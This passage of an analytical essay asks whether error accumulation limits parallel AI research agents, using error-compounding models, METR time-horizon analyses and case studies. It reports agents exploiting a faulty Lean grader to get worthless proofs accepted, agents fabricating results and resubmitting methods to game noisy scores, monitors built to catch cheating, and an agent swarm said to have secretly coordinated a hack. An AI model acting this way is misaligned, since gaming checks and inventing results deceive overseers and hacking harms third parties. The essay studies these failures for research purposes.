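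Trammell's reasons are that experiments take time, coordination is hard and copies of a model share biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Bohr together. But he doesn't argue that errors accumulate, so the sceptic has to argue for that separately.

### What unchecked results do to later ones

Suppose that each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a new result rests on 20 earlier ones that nobody has checked. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is

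$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The decline is steeper if the earlier results have unchecked foundations too. Suppose each result rests on only two from the previous generation and has its own 5% chance of a new error. If $v_g$ is the share of sound results in generation $g$, and the two foundations share no ancestors, then

$$v_{g+1} = 0.95\,v_g^2.$$

The share falls from 95% in the first generation to 86%, 70%, 46%, 20% and finally 4% in the sixth.

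This probably exaggerates the damage, because a conclusion can still be justified when one piece of evidence for it turns out to be false. In the water-filter example, the plan to replace the pump was also based on an engineer's inspection. People or agents may also discover that a result is false when something that depends on it fails.

The number of agents doesn't appear in either calculation. If each result rests on 20 unchecked ones, its foundations are sound 36% of the time, whether ten agents are working or a thousand. The thousand would still produce a hundred times as many sound results, though nobody would know which ones they were. Accumulating errors therefore limit the gain from adding agents only if a larger group makes the errors worse or harder to find.

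### What checking costs

If checking a result takes $c$ times as long as producing it, a group that checks everything produces less by a factor of $1+c$. When $c$ is 1, a thousand agents deliver 500 checked results in the time they would have taken to produce 1,000 unchecked ones, and ten agents deliver five instead of ten. Halving output is a large loss, but the fraction lost doesn't grow with the number of agents, so the larger group is still a hundred times as productive.

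In *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2023) prove that a constant amount of checking can keep errors from building up in a mathematical model. In the model, results arrive one at a time. Each builds on one or more earlier results and has a fixed chance of introducing an error. Some new results also trigger a check of the results they build on, going back a limited number of steps. If a check finds a false result, the model marks the whole path from there to the new result as false, and later results stop building on it.

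For any error rate below 100%, checks that are frequent and deep enough eventually eliminate every error, even though some arrivals check nothing. This holds even if an adversary controls a small enough share of the arrivals. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) had found the same pattern in a simpler model and also shown that shallow or infrequent checks are not enough. In the newer model, errors can survive forever, however deep the checks go, if the share of arrivals that check is lower than the error rate.

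The theorem guarantees that the amount of checking is constant, but that amount can still be large. If every result rests on 20 others, checking two levels back could mean examining 420 results. The model also assumes that an agent can check every result, and a sceptic should question that assumption.

### When the cost becomes a ceiling

The table shows the chance that all of a new result's inputs are correct if each has a 5% chance of being wrong before checking. Each check catches 80% of false results and, for simplicity, never rejects a true one.

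| Checks on each input | 20 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | practically zero |
| One | 81% | 12% |
| Three, independent mistakes | 99% | 92% |
| Three, identical mistakes | 81% | 12% |

If the checks make mistakes independently, each one cuts the remaining errors to a fifth, so a result that depends on ten times as many inputs needs only one or two more checks to stay as reliable. Similarly, step-by-step voting needs only a slightly larger lead for a much longer task. But if the checks all miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing. These shared blind spots limit reliability, and the limit does more damage as results depend on more inputs.

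Agents' blind spots overlap considerably. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models judging answers were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The proof by Brandenberger and colleagues allows for checks that sometimes miss an error, but only if they miss it independently. Agents would never mark an error that none of them can recognise. Trammell says that AI teams are much less varied in their thinking than human teams today, but he expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make them more varied, which would weaken this part of the argument.

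Dependence could increase in a larger or faster group. More agents produce more results for each newcomer to draw on. If agents also work 50 times as fast as people while outside checks still run at human speed, 50 times as many generations of work can accumulate before the first check.

Checks that need human time can limit parallel research even if agents share no blind spots. Suppose each agent produces one result a week and people can check 200. Every agent beyond the 200th then adds only unchecked work. Checking only a sample of results would allow for more agents, but only up to a point. With a 5% error rate, the theorem's condition for errors to survive is met once fewer than 5% of new results include a check, which here means more than 4,000 results a week.

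Scarce experiments have the same effect. If confirming a result takes a large training run, agents have to compete for computers, and if it takes a six-month trial, they have to wait. More computing power allows more experiments side by side, but as Trammell notes, shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. He also expects these limits on parallel research to rise as tools for working in parallel improve. Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends partly on how fast they rise, which he says hardly anyone has studied.

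### Ord's half-life

A model of how single agents fail seems to further support the sceptic's case. It uses measurements described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks, mainly in software, and fits a curve relating their success rates to the time a human expert needs for each task. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This time indicates how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can work alone.

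Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, where failing any one ends the attempt. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

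An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a $2^{-10}$ chance, or about one in 1,000, of completing a project that would take a person 40 hours. If 1,000 such agents each attempted the whole project independently, there would be a 62% chance that at least one succeeded, and someone would still have to identify the successful attempt. If the project could instead be split into 40 one-hour pieces, with a perfect check after each, the agent would complete a piece 84% of the time and need an average of 1.19 attempts per piece. The project would then take about 48 hours of work instead of 40, plus the checks.

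Even if Ord's model is exactly right, it describes how errors accumulate between checks, and those errors limit parallel research mainly where nobody can divide the work and check the pieces. Such work may be common. METR chooses tasks that don't split easily, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem, and doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task.

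### Testing the model

Ord's model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Success reaches 80% at a task length of

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The mismatch was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's older set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For that 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

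One possible reason is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

in which a κ of 1 gives Ord's model and a lower κ means a falling hazard. Every model came out below 1, with the best at 0.6 to 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard. A falling hazard would be good news for very long tasks, but it also means more failures on short ones than Ord first predicted. It doesn't fully explain the Claude result either. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, and a horizon of 27 minutes requires a κ of about 0.48. Ord was puzzled that the fitted value for this model was no lower than for others.

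Part of the mismatch may come from how METR fits its curve. METR assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR (2026) tested this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its ratio would be 0.29, close to Ord's prediction.

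The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A horizon of 27 minutes lies in that range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

The explanation that matters most for parallel research is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant within each task, yet its overall 80% and 50% horizons are 21 and 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's data contain such differences. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a thousand copies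 would help with the mixed third, provided someone could recognise a success, but probably not with the third it always failed.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves alone can't distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards. The 27-minute figure is therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but not against a constant hazard within each one. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that solves 60% of tasks will succeed on both of two runs of the same task 36% of the time if the tasks are equally hard, but 60% of the time if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

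Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. Nine of ten strong models in the newer data showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising hazard would fit the idea that mistakes compound, but the same results could mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. The analysis also rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and drafting.

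Ord's original model did better in mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 computational problems. They sorted the problems into six groups by human solution time and fitted an exponential decline to the average success rates of each of 22 model configurations. The median fit explained 92% of the variation between groups, but the fit for GPT-5.1 explained only 47%. The three strongest models had 80% horizons of 1 to 1.35 hours and 50% horizons of 2.6 to 4.3 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore much closer to the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts than to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.09. But these problems often depend on finding one mathematical shortcut, so a good fit is weak evidence for Ord's explanation, which involves a long chain of steps that can each fail.

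### Where research can correct itself

Defenders of parallel research can reply that science has always contained errors and corrected them through replication. Human researchers also make mistakes, share assumptions and wait for experiments. Errors make a thousand agents less useful than a thousand people only if the agents make more errors, share more of them or correct fewer.

A full replication takes about as much work as the original, so $c$ is roughly 1 and output halves. That is affordable if labour is cheap, as it may be when the researchers are AIs. But like any second check, a replication helps only if it doesn't repeat the original mistake, for example because it uses new data or another method.

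The reply is strongest in formal mathematics. Proof checkers are fast and don't tend to miss the same errors that agents miss, so later theorems can build on earlier ones to any depth, provided the checker is sound and the theorems are the intended ones. The reply is next strongest in software, where tests are also fast but less complete.

AI research itself falls in between. Agents can cheaply rerun a small experiment to check whether a change speeds up training, so errors about that needn't accumulate. But checking whether the change also works in a very large model may take a training run that a company can afford only occasionally.

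The sceptic's case is strongest where checking results is slow or depends on judgement. A thousand agents can propose drugs or water filters much faster than anyone can test them. Forecasting and conceptual work may have no decisive test for years, so agents have to rely on reviewers that may find the same wrong argument convincing.

These judgements about fields are inferred from what checks require, not from measurements of large research groups. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the wider debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would show the group size at which extra agents stop helping, but not whether errors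 are the reason. To find out, researchers could also recheck a sample of each group's results, and compare groups that share findings immediately with groups that share them only after a check.

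## What groups of AI research agents have shown

Few groups of research agents have been studied closely, but their work ranges from formal proofs, which a program can check, to open questions that only experts can judge. Roughly speaking, the agents did best on formal proofs and worst on open questions, as expected if errors limit parallel research mainly where checking is hard. However, the formal proofs went wrong in a way that a sound proof checker is supposed to prevent.

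### Formal proofs and a faulty grader

In the DeepMind experiment, the 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They proved 37 of the 71 conjectures in 57 minutes, then claimed the other 34 in 27 minutes by exploiting the flaw in the grader. Proofs were accepted almost twice as fast after the agents stopped producing real ones. By the end, the grader had accepted proofs of all 71 conjectures, although 48% of those proofs were worthless.

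The false proofs also stopped agents from looking for real ones. Each problem locked permanently once the grader accepted a proof of it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Honest agents kept working on hard problems until none were left. Even without the lock, the group might not have solved many of the remaining 34, since the set included open conjectures.

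Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents responded.

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit despite the rule against cheating | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and protested | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Only 38% of the agents knew about the exploit. More than a third of those used it, or 14% of all the agents. The agents were also competing for a shrinking pool of problems, so these figures don't give a clean estimate of how readily agents copy a cheat. The controlled experiments on copied cheating are better evidence. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

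The agents that protested were right but could do little about the problem. One audited the library and told three other agents that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Bug reports went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. Agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

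The DeepMind researchers want to give agents those powers. They treat the library as a commons, a shared resource that any user can spoil, and draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage such resources. Their proposal includes channels that people and agents can audit, a way to settle disputes, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence. They argue that repairing graders is not enough, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix known ones. They also warn against cutting off communication, because the channels that spread the cheat also let other agents discover it.

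This remedy is plausible but untested. An agent that can remove a bad proof can also remove a good one, so the group needs a reliable way to decide who is right. In formal mathematics, a repaired grader could settle disputes by rechecking the whole library. The procedure would also have to be fast. A vote would have been hard to organise within 27 minutes when 62% of the agents hadn't noticed a problem, so the group would probably have needed to suspend disputed proofs immediately.

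Cutting agents off from one another may not work. The Next Web notes that agents denied a communication channel have built their own. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company.

### Proofs that nobody has fully checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results and written largely by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Accounts of the release describe a single model, not a population of agents, but some manuscripts build on others, so an error in one can still spread to those that build on it.

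About 42% of the main results come with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest have proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. When OpenAI released an earlier set of proofs, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. In a test built from open conjectures, Epoch AI avoids this difficulty by accepting only formal proofs.

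Errors were found within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

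The three withdrawals are a small, real example of an error passing into later work. The rollback succeeded because OpenAI knew which manuscripts depended on the faulty argument and could withdraw them together.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only the problems people have found so far, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about proofs that haven't been formalized in Lean. Bad writing will make errors harder to find. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Even with a Lean proof, people have to check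 that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

Comparing the October release with an earlier one shows how output can grow faster than checking. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. If the 42% figure applies to the October release's 372 groups of results, about 156 were formally checked and about 216 were not. The October release then had about 37 times as many results as the earlier one and about 16 times as many formally checked results. Mathematicians received many more checked results than before, and an even larger number that they would have to check themselves.

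### Research with a score

Most results in AI research cannot be certified by a program, but a benchmark can show whether a new method does better than an old one. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) used a benchmark to test whether automated laboratories make more progress when they can read one another's papers. Each laboratory was a small team of o3-mini agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that would help another model, gpt-4o-mini, solve MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. They posted their papers to a shared archive and normally read five papers from it before writing a new one.

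| Set-up | Papers written | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini without a new method | none | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, without its earlier papers | 40 | 73.8% |
| One laboratory, with its earlier papers | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing their papers | 120 | 79.8% |

Reading earlier papers helped the laboratory. Without access to them, it made little progress after writing about ten papers. The best method it found with access also raised gpt-4o-mini's accuracy on three other tests, including from 63.1% to 70.8% on one that covers many academic subjects. So the method worked beyond the 500 problems it was developed on, although Schmidgall and Moor describe the laboratory's better methods as mostly variations on existing ones.

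The benefit of adding laboratories is less clear. Three laboratories cost about $280 to run, compared with $92 for one, and their best method scored only 1.6 points higher. That gain could be due to chance, because a score of 78% on 500 problems has a standard error of almost two points, and the best of 120 papers is likely to score higher than the best of 40 by luck alone. The parallel laboratories did reach 76.2% sooner, after seven papers instead of 23. But if that means seven papers each, they had written about 21 in total, so working in parallel saved time but little work.

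Some of the papers contained invented results. When code failed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method to remove the error. In other cases, the program printed realistic figures without running an experiment, or the agent writing the paper made up numbers for a method that had never worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring the drafts contributed, because papers that report better results tend to score higher. A large share of the experiments also failed completely because of bugs.

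Schmidgall and Moor reported accuracy only after people had checked the code and output by hand, so the figures in the table should not include invented results. But the archive made each paper available to the other laboratories as soon as it was submitted, so a laboratory could have based its next idea on an invented result. Schmidgall and Moor don't measure how often this happened. The steady improvement suggests that false papers didn't stop progress, probably because each laboratory had to test its own method, whatever had inspired it.

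*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used much stronger agents and built more of the checking into the system. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models to correct failures such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one of ten failures for up to 48 hours, sharing its results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and spent about 30 minutes training the target model. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

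For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

If the untrained model scored 60% and the trained one 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if the method fails to improve even one of them. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting a weakness in a single benchmark.

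One monitor also read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. A second monitor compared the code with the paper. The system locked each paper before the agent saw its result, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to suit the outcome. It also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

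Chen and colleagues finally checked the methods on tests that the agents had not been optimising for. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also tested selected methods with Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly persisted. However, the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them, and the main models targeted had only about two to seven billion parameters.

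Such tests become more important as a group makes more attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and random error moves each score by about two points, the highest score will probably be about five points too high. With 1,500 methods, it will probably be about seven points too high. A larger group will therefore produce more impressive false successes unless someone retests the winner on new data. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison with 28 human researchers. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that people worked on. However, the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the people could not test or revise their proposals.

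Some agents tried to exploit this randomness. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one cheat reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. This outcome was much better than in the DeepMind run, probably in part because the system checked each method's code before scoring it and sharing the result. The model and the task were also different, which may also explain some of the improvement.

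A little evidence suggests that sharing results helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum for the work on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on earlier research. Adding more agents of the same kind might mostly produce more versions of that approach.

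In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The task was more realistic, but the score is weaker evidence because the agent was trying to raise it, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

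### Research that only experts can judge

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no benchmark for judging whether an idea was good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, a lead agent that could delegate work to subagents had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, and additional money for experiments.

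The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the AI's papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could spot weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss. But they knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study also disclose that they were publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement in AI.

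The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues were good at catching wrong numbers. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers. In another case, a replication seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all of their technical problems without help.

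The agents made their worst errors when interpreting results. In the study of unfamiliar data, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but never reconsidered whether a detector was possible. In the other study, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

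The agents' own AI reviewers correctly found their paper inadequate, but this was of limited use because the agents kept the same research plan. Over 15 rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the rest.

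Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent framework to test whether the software or the model had caused the failures. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and failed to make a new contribution. Two questions are still a very small sample, and both required the originality expected at a top conference. Much of the work in AI companies may be closer to the benchmark tasks that Chen and colleagues set.

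The two studies are worth comparing because they used the same main model. In the study with a benchmark, a bad idea got a low score within about an hour and the agents moved on, while in the study without one, a bad decision on the first day shaped the rest of the project. Checking can't explain the whole difference, because improving on an untrained model is also easier than writing a paper that a leading conference would accept.

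In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research meant to establish that a future AI system is safe includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that both people and agents could miss the same systematic errors in it. Developers could then wrongly believe they had made a system safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it would be difficult to test because an experiment needs a trustworthy way to identify the errors that everyone else has missed.

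### Correct results per agent

None of these studies measures how the number of correct results changes as the number of research agents grows. Let $R(N)$ be the number of results that $N$ agents produce in a fixed time, and $v(N)$ the share that are correct. The yield is then

$$Y(N) = R(N)\,v(N).$$

Suppose that doubling the number of agents doubles the number of results. If the share that is correct falls from 90% to 60%, the group still produces more correct results than before, but if it falls below 45%, the group produces fewer. Even an increase in correct results may not be worthwhile if people then have to sort through many more false ones to find them.

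The DeepMind run provides both quantities for one group size. Its 100 agents had 71 proofs accepted, of which 52% were genuine, so the yield was 37. The run doesn't show whether ten agents would have found fewer genuine proofs, or more because they missed the flaw in the grader. *AgentRxiv* compares one laboratory with three by their best score, not by how many of their papers were correct. Chen and colleagues varied whether agents could share results, but kept five agents in each team. The share of OpenAI's manuscripts that is correct will remain unknown until someone checks the results that have no formal proof.
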